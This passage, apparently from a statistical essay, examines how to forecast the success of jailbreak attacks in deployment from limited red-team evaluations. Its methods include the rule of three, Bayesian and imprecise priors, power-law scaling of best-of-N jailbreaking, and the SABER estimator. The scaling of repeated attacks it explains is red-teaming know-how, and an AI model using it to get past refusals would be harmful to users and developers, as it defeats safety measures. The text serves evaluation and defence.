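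Frequentists have better tools than the plug-in. A prediction interval aims to contain the future count with a stated probability, over repeated pairs of evaluation and deployment. One method that Tian and colleagues describe combines past and future data to eliminate the unknown rate. When each attempt either succeeds or fails, fixing the total number of successes does this, because the number that fall in the evaluation then follows the urn formula, whatever the rate.

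Suppose the total is one, so that the success in the evaluation is the only one there will ever be. The chance that it fell among the first 100 attempts out of 10,100 is 100/10,100, or 0.99%. With only 100 further attempts, the chance is 100/200, or 50%. These are almost the same as the 0.98% and 50% that matching gave for a clean run, and far from the 10^−44 that came from treating 1% as known. The agreement supports the defence of matching after a mixed record, and shows that the absurd figure comes from the plug-in shortcut, not from frequentist methods as such.

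The two percentages still mean different things. The frequentist's 0.99% is an upper limit on how often a procedure goes wrong. If a team predicts at least one success in 10,000 further attempts whenever the first 100 have produced any, it will make that prediction wrongly in at most 0.99% of all repetitions, including those in which the evaluation finds nothing.

The guarantee can hold even if the prediction is usually wrong in the repetitions where the team sees one success. Suppose the true rate is one in a million. Only about 1 evaluation in 10,000 then records a success, so the team rarely makes the prediction and the guarantee holds easily. But 99% of the predictions it does make are wrong, because at that rate there is a 99% chance of no success in 10,000 attempts. The team can't tell from its own record whether it is in this situation.

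A frequentist who wants a probability for this particular deployment, given this particular record, therefore has to add something, such as a prior or a distribution of success rates across similar models, estimated from earlier releases. Either would supply the missing predictive rule, and the theorems about exchangeable beliefs would apply to that rule. A frequentist who wants only long-run guarantees doesn't need a predictive rule.

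### Coherence and accuracy

The theorems concern whether a person's beliefs are consistent. They don't show that a/N is a poor estimate, or that red teams tend to report rates that are too low or too high. If attempts are independent and the true rate is 1%, the frequency in 100 attempts has a root-mean-square error of about 1.0 percentage point. Laplace's rule is coherent at every sample size, but its error here is about 1.4 points because it adds an imaginary success, which raises the forecast. At a true rate of 50%, Laplace's rule does slightly better than the frequency.

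Coherence does not guarantee accuracy either. If the true rate is 1%, someone as certain of a 5% rate as Ann is of hers will always forecast four percentage points too high. How accurately a short evaluation predicts a long deployment depends on the model and its attackers, and only data from repeated attempts can show how accurate it is.

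## What can be forecast when the red team never succeeded?

Evaluations of well-defended models often record no successful attacks. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, all 1,100 human attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 failed. Frequency matching is useless on such a record because it puts the probability of no successful attacks in deployment at exactly 1, however long deployment lasts. After 1,000 failed attempts, it gives the next attempt a 0/1,000 chance of success, then 0/1,001 if that one fails too, and so on. It would make the same forecast after a single failed attempt.

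Suppose a red team has made 1,000 attempts without success, and the model will face a million more in deployment. Reasonable-looking methods give probabilities from 0.001 to 0.999 that at least one of those million will succeed.

### The rule of three

One way to start is to ask how high the success rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − θ)^N. It falls to 5% when

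θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For large N this is close to −ln(0.05)/N, or 2.996/N, which rounds to 3/N and gives the rule its name. For 1,000 attempts the exact limit is 0.299% and the rule gives 0.3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients.

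The 95% confidence level is how often the procedure gives an upper limit at or above the true rate. It is not the probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.3%; calculating that would require a prior.

The rule is almost no help in predicting whether a million further attempts will all fail, because success rates of zero and 0.299% are both within its limit. If the rate is zero, every attempt will fail, but at 0.299% about 3,000 will succeed, and the probability that none do is 0.05^1,000, or about 10^−1301.

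The record does limit the number of successes. If A of the 1,001,000 attempts succeed, the urn formula gives the chance that none of the A falls in the evaluation, which drops below 5% when A reaches about 3,000. A team that predicts fewer than 3,000 successes whenever its evaluation has none will therefore be wrong in at most 5% of repetitions. For shorter deployments, multiplying 3/N by M gives a limit that is slightly too low. With 1,000 further attempts, it gives three successes, while the urn formula gives four.

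*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on the rule, warns that combining several of these limits compounds their pessimism. If ten targets each survive 100 attempts, the rule gives each an upper limit of 3%. But if all ten rates really were 3%, the chance of seeing no successes in any of them would be about 1 in 17 trillion. Pooling the 1,000 attempts gives a limit of 0.3% on the average rate.

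### How the forecast depends on the prior

With a mixing distribution μ over the success rate, the chance of a clean deployment after a clean evaluation is

P(no success in M attempts) = ∫ (1 − θ)^(N + M) dμ(θ) / ∫ (1 − θ)^N dμ(θ).

With Laplace's uniform prior, the chance of no successes in the next M attempts after N failures is (N + 1)/(N + M + 1), or 0.001 in the example, so the chance of at least one success is 0.999. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who calculated in 1847 that after 100 instances with the same outcome, the formula gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all having that outcome. De Morgan found this "at variance with all our notions" and attributed it to everything else people know being left out of the formula.

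Another standard choice for someone with no particular opinion is Jeffreys' prior, the Beta distribution with α = β = 1/2. It puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform does. With this prior, the chance of a clean deployment is about √[N/(N + M)] = 0.032, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.97.

The truncated Haldane density, proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], needs a lowest possible rate. It also needs a highest possible rate near 1, but the exact value doesn't matter because 1,000 failures rule out rates that high. With the lowest rate set at one in a million, the chance of at least one success is again about 0.97. At one in a billion it is 0.52, and at one in a trillion 0.34. The chance falls because lowering the limit adds rates so small that even a million attempts would probably all fail.

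The last prior, the one behind Haldane's 1932 rule, puts half the belief on success being impossible and spreads the other half evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. N attempts without a success multiply the odds that success is impossible by N + 1, which is 1,001 here. The probability that success is possible is then 1/1,002, and the chance of at least one success in deployment is about 0.001.

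| Prior | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Expected successes in a million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 1,002 | 998 | 0.999 |
| Jeffreys' | 1 in 2,002 | 500 | 0.97 |
| Truncated Haldane, from one in a million | 1 in 6,300 | 158 | 0.97 |
| Truncated Haldane, from one in a billion | 1 in 13,200 | 76 | 0.52 |
| Half "impossible", half uniform | 1 in a million | 1 | 0.001 |

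The evaluation provides almost no evidence about this disagreement, so more careful arithmetic can't settle it. The chance of a clean evaluation is 99% if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and 100% if it is zero. The clean record therefore shifts the odds between these two hypotheses by a factor of only 1.01, although a success in deployment is practically certain under the first and impossible under the second. A thousand failures are good evidence against rates well above 1 in 1,000. But the forecast for a million attempts depends mostly on how the forecaster divides belief among the rates below that, and the data barely change that division.

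The 0.001 in the last row also depends on the prior. The uniform half of that prior puts 99.9% of its weight on rates above 1 in 1,000, which the evaluation was able to test. If the forecaster still gives "impossible" a probability of one half, but spreads the other half according to the Haldane density cut off at one in a billion, the chance of at least one success is 0.13.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, make the same point with a medical example. An older contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. Symmetric Beta priors, which statisticians often call noninformative, give 95% limits from almost zero to 1.8%. Winkler et al. prefer to use what doctors already know. A prior centred on the old agent's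 risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below five times that, lowers the limit to 0.11%. A red team could similarly centre its prior on the success rate for the developer's previous model, if it has reason to think the new model is similar.

They also warn that a pessimistic input can produce an optimistic conclusion. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the false positive rate, but 5.3% using the prior they judged realistic. A red team can make the same mistake with a judge that has never raised a false alarm. If the team assumes the highest false alarm rate consistent with the judge's record, it will dismiss the judge's first reported success too easily.

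### Lower and upper probabilities

A forecaster with no defensible prior can give a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Nonparametric predictive inference does this with an assumption that Bruce Hill proposed in 1968. He assumed that, given n measurements on a line, the next one is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps they create, counting the two open ends.

Attack results are zeros and ones, so they have no positions on a line. *Low structure imprecise predictive inference for Bayes' problem* (Coolen, 1998) gives them positions using a device from Thomas Bayes. Each attempt is represented by a ball that comes to rest somewhere along a table, and it counts as a success if the ball stops to the left of a hidden line. After N attempts with a successes, the balls divide the table into N + 1 gaps. Of these, a lie entirely on the success side, and one contains the hidden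 line. If the next ball is equally likely to land in each gap, the next attempt succeeds with a probability between a/(N + 1) and (a + 1)/(N + 1). The observed frequency, a/N, always lies between these bounds.

For longer deployments, Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner (2007), in *Nonparametric predictive comparison of proportions*, give the upper probability of at least y successes in M attempts after a clean evaluation as

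C(N + M − y, N) / C(N + M, N).

For y = 1, the upper probability is M/(N + M). The lower probability is zero, so in the example the chance of at least one success is between 0 and 0.999. The upper probability of at least 3,000 successes is just under 5%, which agrees with the limit from the urn formula because the two calculations are the same.

Coolen (2005), in *On Nonparametric Predictive Inference and Objective Bayesianism*, explains that the lower and upper probabilities can be read as prices. The lower probability is the most someone would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would sell it for. An insurer relying only on the 1,000 attempts would therefore charge at least 99.9 cents per dollar of cover against a successful attack in deployment, and would pay nothing for the same cover.

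The range is useful when the deployment is much shorter than the evaluation. It is 0 to 1% for ten further attempts and 0 to 9% for 100. Hill thought his assumption might be "the fundamental solution to the problem of induction". Coolen more modestly recommends it when people know very little besides the data or choose not to use what they know.

The imprecise Dirichlet model, due to the statistician Peter Walley, reaches similar answers by using many priors at once. For results that are either 0 or 1, it takes every Beta rule whose imaginary successes and failures add up to a fixed number s. Moving all of s from one side to the other gives

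lower probability = a/(N + s), upper probability = (a + s)/(N + s).

With s = 1, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after 1,000 failures is between 0 and 1 in 1,001. With s = 2, the upper value is about 1 in 500. The chance of at least one success in a million attempts is between 0 and 0.999 with s = 1, the same range as in Coolen's method, and between 0 and 0.999999 with s = 2.

One attraction of Walley's model is that its forecast doesn't depend on how finely someone sorts the results. If a red team divides failed attempts into refusals and partial compliance, Laplace's rule for three categories gives full compliance a chance of 1 in 1,003 instead of 1 in 1,002. The change is much larger in small samples. *Immediate prediction under exchangeability and representation insensitivity* (de Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur, 2007) reports Walley's argument that no system of single-valued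 probabilities can avoid this dependence. Requiring forecasts to avoid it still doesn't determine a unique method. De Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015), in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*, found infinitely many other systems that satisfy both this requirement and a second one about restricting attention to some of the categories.

A range from 0 to 0.999 is the right answer for someone who has no opinion about rates below 1 in 1,000, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to release a model. Narrowing it would require information beyond the 1,000 results.

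### How many attempts would be enough?

If all N red-team attempts failed, nonparametric predictive inference gives a probability of at least N/(N + M) that all M attempts in deployment will fail too. Raising this lower bound to 95% takes 19 failed red-team attempts for every attempt in deployment, and raising it to 99% takes 99. Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner (2007), in *Nonparametric Predictive Inference for Bernoulli quantities*, apply the formula to a machine with eight parts that must all work. A lower bound of 99% on the probability that the machine works takes 792 tests without a failure. If the machine has twelve parts and needs only eight of them, 15 such tests are enough. Tolerating a few failures therefore greatly reduces the number of tests needed, but this doesn't help when a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

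Forecasting a 95% chance that a million deployment attempts will all fail takes 19 million red-team attempts without a success. The rule of three leads to a larger number. A 95% chance that all million fail requires a success rate below about 1 in 20 million, and showing that with 95% confidence takes 58 million failed red-team attempts in a row.

Engineers met this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that a period without failures, taken alone, supports only about an even chance that the system will run equally long again without failing. The uniform prior gives nearly the same result, since after N failed attacks the chance that the next N also fail is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which is close to one half when N is large.

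Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. On average, the first failure would take more than 1.1 million years to appear with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

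Red teams are in a better position because they can run many attempts in parallel, without waiting for real time to pass. Butler and Finelli allow for this. If a system handles one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing would take only 16 days. Whether a red team can test enough depends on how many attempts it can make for each one that attackers will make. Gray Swan's competition collected 1.8 million attempts in a month, so 19 million automated ones may be feasible. But attackers can automate too, and if they make a billion attempts, the red team needs 19 billion.

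Testing a program to the one-in-a-billion standard would still take too long if testers fixed each fault as they found it. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut a program's failure probability per input from 98% to below 0.1%. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would bring the program to the standard, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

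A developer that patches a successful attack and then records 1,000 failed attacks may report zero successes in 1,000. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite an earlier result that it is more cautious to keep counting the original software failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. In one of their examples with a uniform prior, a claim that requires 4,602 tests if the software never fails requires 9,229 if it fails once. The cautious count may be too harsh if the fix worked, but readers need to know whether a reported zero covers all testing or only tests since the last patch.

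### Evidence beyond the number of attempts

If test counts alone can't support a strong claim, support also has to come from knowledge of how the system works or how its makers built it. Conservative Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results without requiring a complete prior. An assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the most pessimistic forecast.

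Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the success rate of attacks on a model is at most one in a million, but can't say how the remaining 1% of probability is distributed. In the worst case, all of that 1% is on a success rate of 100%, so the next attempt has about a 1% chance of success. After 1,000 failed attempts, the worst case is instead that the original 1% was all on a rate of about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is at most about 1 in 210,000.

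So the 1,000 attempts have improved the worst-case forecast for the next attempt by a factor of about 2,000. They do almost nothing for the forecast over a million. Salako and Muhammad derive the general solution for an assessor who assigns probabilities to several ranges of rates. After a clean evaluation, the worst prior puts the probability of each range at a single point. Ranges below a critical rate y have it at their upper end, ranges above y have it at their lower end, and the range that contains y has it at y. If φ is the worst-case chance of a clean deployment, the critical rate satisfies

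φ = (1 − y)^M × (N + M)/N.

For the expert who is 99% sure, the worst-case chance of at least one success in a million attempts is 63.6%, the same as before the evaluation.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, treat the case in which the assessor gives a probability P to the system having no relevant fault at all. The worst prior puts all the remaining belief on a single rate q, so the chance of a clean deployment is at least the minimum over q of

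[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(N + M)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^N].

With P = 50% and 1,000 further attempts, the minimum chance of no successes is 83%, which is a useful guarantee. With a million further attempts it is 50.2%, so the chance of at least one success is at most 49.8%, compared with the 0.1% given by the prior with a uniform second half. The worst q is then about 1 in 130,000. At that rate, the evaluation would produce no successes more than 99% of the time, but deployment would almost certainly produce at least one.

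Both forecasters gave "impossible" a probability of one half. The uniform half looks more pessimistic before testing because it makes frequent successes likely, so an evaluation with no successes nearly eliminates it and leaves most of the probability on "impossible". Strigini and Povyakalo warn about this reversal, and add that the worst prior for one question need not be the worst for another.

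The guarantee is therefore only about as good as the case for P. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence: earlier products of the same process that turned out to have no faults, and verification steps known to catch a high share of faults. Neither is easy to establish, since nobody can be certain that an earlier product had no faults. They propose replacing "no faults" with a failure rate very close to zero, which changes the result in the example only slightly. If the assessor gives a probability of one half to a rate of at most 1 in 100 million, the worst-case chance of at least one success rises from 49.8% to 50.3%.

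The replacement suits language models because they usually sample their words at random, which gives even very unlikely answers some small probability. A developer can sometimes make a stronger case by restricting what the surrounding system can do. An agent with no means of sending email can't forward a user's private mail, whatever an attacker persuades it to write. A record of earlier models withstanding heavy attack in deployment is weaker evidence, because the new model may differ from them and attackers learn.

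All the calculations so far treat attempts as independent once the rate is known. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to assessors who doubt this. It accounts for their doubt when deriving limits on the failure rate after a test with no failures. Salako and Muhammad report from related work that even small departures from independence can change the results considerably. A thousand variations on one failed prompt may therefore be much weaker evidence of a low failure rate than 1,000 attempts based on separate ideas.

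A red team can also get more information from each failed attempt. Jones and colleagues measure how probable the bad output was for each prompt, which distinguishes a model that came close to complying from one that never did, even if both evaluations end with zero successes.

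## Do a few attempts per target predict the success rate after many?

The forecasts so far treat all of a red team's attempts as one exchangeable series, in which only the total number of successes matters. But red teams usually make several attempts at each target, and some targets are much easier than others. In Anthropic's computer-use test, for example, all five successes against Claude Opus 5 fell in one of the 14 scenarios. If all 2,800 attempts were exchangeable, the chance of all five falling in the same scenario would be about 1 in 40,000.

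A weaker condition, called partial exchangeability, fits such results better. Under this condition, reordering the results for one target doesn't change the probability of the full set, but swapping results between targets can. The forecaster therefore needs the number of successes for each target, not just the overall total.

If attempts could go on for ever, each target would have its own long-run success rate, θ. Let G be the distribution of these rates across targets. Then

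ASR@k = 1 − ∫ (1 − θ)^k dG(θ).

G describes real differences between targets, which anyone could measure with enough attempts. The mixing distribution in de Finetti's theorem looks similar, but it describes one forecaster's uncertainty about a single rate.

Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time on every target, or suppose they always succeed on one target in a hundred and never on the other 99. ASR@1 is 1% in both cases, but ASR@100 is 63% in the first and 1% in the second. A red team that makes one attempt per target can't tell these cases apart, however many targets it tries.

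### What n attempts per target can reveal

A second attempt at each target would distinguish the two cases. Both attempts would succeed on 1 target in 10,000 if every target had a 1% success rate, but on 1 in 100 if attempts always succeeded on 1% of targets and never on the rest.

The chance that two attempts at a random target both succeed is the average of θ², and the chance that three all succeed is the average of θ³. These averages are the moments of G. According to *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017), n attempts per target give no information about G beyond its first n moments. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) adds that this limit holds even when the distribution of the counts is known exactly. Testing more targets improves the estimates of the first n moments but does not determine the next one.

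The missing moments can matter a great deal. Here are two sets of targets that no red team could tell apart with two attempts per target:

| | Half the targets at 0%, half at 20% | Four fifths at 5%, one fifth at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 10% | 10% |
| ASR@2 | 18% | 18% |
| ASR@3 | 24.40% | 24.55% |
| ASR@100 | 50% | 99.5% |

A third attempt would reveal the difference in principle, but the red team would need thousands of targets to detect it reliably.

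For k up to n, you can estimate ASR@k without any assumption about G. Suppose c of the n attempts at a target succeeded, and pick k of the n at random. By the urn formula, the chance that they include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

Averaging this over the targets gives an unbiased estimate of ASR@k, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average. For a target with one success in 100 attempts, the formula gives a 10% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

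*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formula is undefined when k is greater than n. No other unbiased formula can replace it, because the expected value of anything calculated from the count is a polynomial in θ of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − θ)^k has degree k.

A biased estimate can still be close to the true value. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) notes that the known moments bound the whole distribution, and for ASR@k those bounds can be tight. The function (1 − θ)^1,000 is very close to a polynomial of degree 100, so the first 100 moments would determine ASR@1,000 to within about 0.002 percentage points. For ASR@10,000, the same argument guarantees only that the range of possible values is at most about 31 percentage points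 wide.

Those figures assume an unlimited number of targets. With a few hundred, the moments are far too uncertain for this to work. A target breaks when an attempt on it first succeeds. Suppose 30 targets have survived 100 attempts each. In the next 1,000 attempts on each, none will break if their success rates are all zero, but about 19 will if the rates are all 0.1%. A target with a rate of 0.1% survives 100 attempts 90% of the time, so a small red team has little evidence about which case it is in.

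The results for other targets help in estimating one target's success rate. Tian and colleagues give the example of a large collection of coins, each tossed twice, in which about a quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land heads once and tails once. Nearly all the coins must then be close to fair, so the best estimate for a coin that landed heads twice is about 50%, although its observed frequency is 100%. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) compares ways of estimating G from t attempts at each of many targets. With enough targets, the error of the best methods shrinks in proportion to 1/t. If you use each target's observed frequency as its rate, the error shrinks only as 1/√t, however many targets there are.

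That error is the average distance between true and estimated rates, with a given distance counted equally at every rate. In a forecast over 1,000 attempts, however, an error of 0.1 percentage points matters far more near zero than at a rate of 50%, where it hardly matters. Forecasters therefore usually assume a shape for G near zero and fit it to the data.

### Why success rates follow power laws

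The usual shape comes from a regularity that Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, observed. They submitted up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and found that the results for many models roughly followed

−log(ASR@k) = a × k^(−b).

When ASR@k is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to 1 − ASR@k, the fraction of targets not yet broken. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would halve that fraction.

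Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the success rate after 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, and 4.6 when they included similar forecasts for images and audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for models whose final success rate was high. For some models, including GPT-4o, the success rate also rose slightly faster than the power law predicted.

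A power law is surprising here because the chance that one target survives k attempts is (1 − θ)^k, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that individual targets follow this exponential and traced the power law to the differences between them.

After k attempts, most of the unbroken targets have success rates below about 1/k. If the fraction of targets with rates below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, the unbroken fraction is therefore roughly proportional to k^(−b). For example, if the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, b is 1 and the unbroken fraction is exactly 1/(k + 1). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of success rates θ is proportional to θ^(b − 1) near zero, the unbroken fraction follows a power law with exponent b at large k. They also prove that the converse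 holds under mild conditions.

This also explains an exception. When Hughes and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had succeeded at least once within the available number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

### SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. It assumes that the success rates of the targets follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. For large k,

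1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent α comes from the density near zero, so it determines how quickly repeated attempts break the remaining targets.

SABER chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. In effect, it applies a Beta rule to each target, using all the targets to estimate the numbers of imaginary successes and failures. A target with no successes in 100 attempts therefore gets a low but nonzero estimated rate.

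The version that usually worked best replaces the constant C with the measured ASR@n:

1 − ASR@k ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α.

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator, because it starts from a measured value and uses the fitted distribution only to extend it.

They tested the method on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three automated attackers, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. The judges were HarmBench's own classifier and GPT-4.1-mini. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000, then tried to predict it from a sample of 100 of those attempts per request. For comparison, they also made a forecast that took each request's observed frequency, c/100, as its true rate. The table shows five of the combinations and the average over all 12.

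| Attacker, model and judge | True ASR@1000 | Forecast from observed frequencies | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench judge | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench judge | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Text augmentation, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT judge | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
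| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench judge | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |
| Average error over all 12, in percentage points | | 12.04 | 1.66 |

(The paper's introduction gives SABER's average error as 1.25 points, but the 12 individual errors average 1.66.)

The forecast from observed frequencies was never too high. It applies frequency matching to each target separately, which fails for targets with no observed successes. A target with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of surviving 100 attempts. If it does, the method assigns it a rate of zero and predicts that it will never break, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is more than 99%. Targets whose observed frequency is too high don't make up for this, because their predicted chance of a success in 1,000 attempts can't exceed 100%.

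If a target breaks even once in 100 attempts, the method predicts that it will almost certainly break within 1,000. Its forecast of ASR@1000 is therefore nearly the same as the measured ASR@100, and its average error of 12 points is roughly the rise from ASR@100 to ASR@1000.

In the 92.6% case, all of the first 100 attempts failed on about 22.8% of the requests. SABER predicted that 900 more attempts would reduce this share to 10.6%, but the actual figure was 7.4%. Its forecasts of the success rate were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and leave its cause to future work.

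An error of 1.66 points is impressive, but it slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because several of the true rates were so close to 100% that a large error was hardly possible. In the last combination in the table, SABER missed by only 2.3 points, but it predicted that 3.6% of the requests would survive when only 1.3% did. That forecast is much too optimistic for a developer who wants to know how many targets will survive.

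The Beta assumption passed a statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations. SABER's largest error, about 6 points, occurred in one of the other three. With only 159 requests, passing the test is weak evidence about the distribution's exact shape near zero, which the forecast depends on. SABER's confidence interval for the anchored estimate covers uncertainty about α but assumes that the Beta shape is right.

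The choice of judge mattered more than the remaining statistical error. For text augmentation against Llama-3.1-8B, the true ASR@1000 was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

The fitted exponents ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, so a ranking based on single attempts can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than text augmentation on the first attempt, but text augmentation overtook it within 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, text augmentation had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, as scored by the HarmBench judge.

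Feng and colleagues also varied the amount of data. Using 80 requests instead of 159 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and using 40 raised it to 2.9. With a total of about 800 attempts, ten attempts at each of 80 requests gave better forecasts than five at each of 159 or twenty at each of 40.

### When the power law fails

A power law fitted to a small number of attempts can go wrong in either direction. Kazdan and colleagues give an example in which the unbroken fraction is the sum of two power laws, one large but quickly shrinking and the other small but persistent. Suppose that

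1 − ASR@k = 0.99/k + 0.01/k^0.1.

A power law through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.12% of the targets will survive 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 0.60%, five times the forecast, and at 10,000 attempts it is about 30 times the forecast. The forecast overestimates the attacker's success here because a small group of very hard targets has almost no effect on the early results.

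Kazdan and colleagues also criticize the usual practice of fitting the line by ordinary regression on the logarithms. Ordinary regression assumes that the points are independent and have equally large errors, but the estimates of ASR@k for different k come from the same attempts and vary in precision. In their tests on jailbreaking, mathematics and programming, the fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%. A Beta distribution fitted directly to the counts did better, much as in SABER.

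The opposite failure occurs when even the hardest target has a success rate clearly above zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a more general law for this case:

1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

If some targets have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law remains. If all targets have rates above some positive minimum, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. Halder and colleagues call this change the polynomial–exponential crossover. It occurs with a truncated Haldane density because that density has a lowest possible rate.

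The crossover is hard to predict from a small number of attempts. With a floor of 0.1%, the exponential factor reduces the unbroken fraction by only about 10% at 100 attempts, so a power law could easily still fit the data. At 1,000 attempts the reduction is 63%, and at 10,000 almost no targets remain unbroken. In the experiments, adding adversarial text to the requests produced the crossover in Llama-3.2-3B, a weak model. A stronger OpenAI model, labelled GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, continued to follow a power law under attack.

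Biroli (*Escaping Alignment*, 2026) argues that this kind of crossover can occur because the list of targets is finite. Any finite list has a hardest target, and once that is the only one likely to remain unbroken, the curve must fall exponentially. In Biroli's data, the crossover came later when the list was longer, as this explanation predicts. It may also explain Halder and colleagues' results, since a stronger attack raises the success rate on the hardest target and so makes the crossover come earlier.

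If that is right, a developer who needs to protect exactly those 159 requests should expect the exponential fall, but it is little help in forecasting failures on other prompts.

Biroli also disputes that the exponent is fixed before the crossover. In tests on 400 harmful requests, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. In Biroli's model, the success rates are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard targets than a Beta distribution, so the unbroken fraction falls faster and faster. This could explain why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues, and most of SABER's, were too low.

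Biroli compared the two shapes on two small open models, using 100 altered versions of each request to predict the results for 10,000 versions. The log-normal model's predictions of the unbroken fraction were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER's Beta distribution. This is the longest extrapolation of the group, but it used a lot of data, with 300 answers sampled for each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 per request.

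Judge errors can also put a floor under the measured success rate. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, no target can have a measured rate below 0.1%, and 1,000 attempts will appear to break 63% of the targets that never produce a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues checked the apparent successes by hand for this reason. Biroli reports that in a blind human review, only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge were actually harmful. The forecasts held up with stricter judges, but they predict the judge's verdicts, not the rate of real harm.

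Researchers don't yet agree on the right curve. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits success against the attacker's computing resources with a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. Feng and colleagues describe an extension of SABER in which some targets can never be broken, so ASR@k levels off below 100%. A hundred attempts per target can't show whether any such targets exist.

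### How far does a tenfold extrapolation reach?

SABER's results are good evidence that 100 attempts per target can predict the outcome of 1,000 under similar conditions, but those conditions were favourable. In all 12 combinations, the attackers broke at least 59% of the requests within the first 100 attempts, which gave plenty of successes for estimating the distribution. Both models are also much weaker than current ones, and Feng and colleagues did not test the most expensive frontier models of the time.

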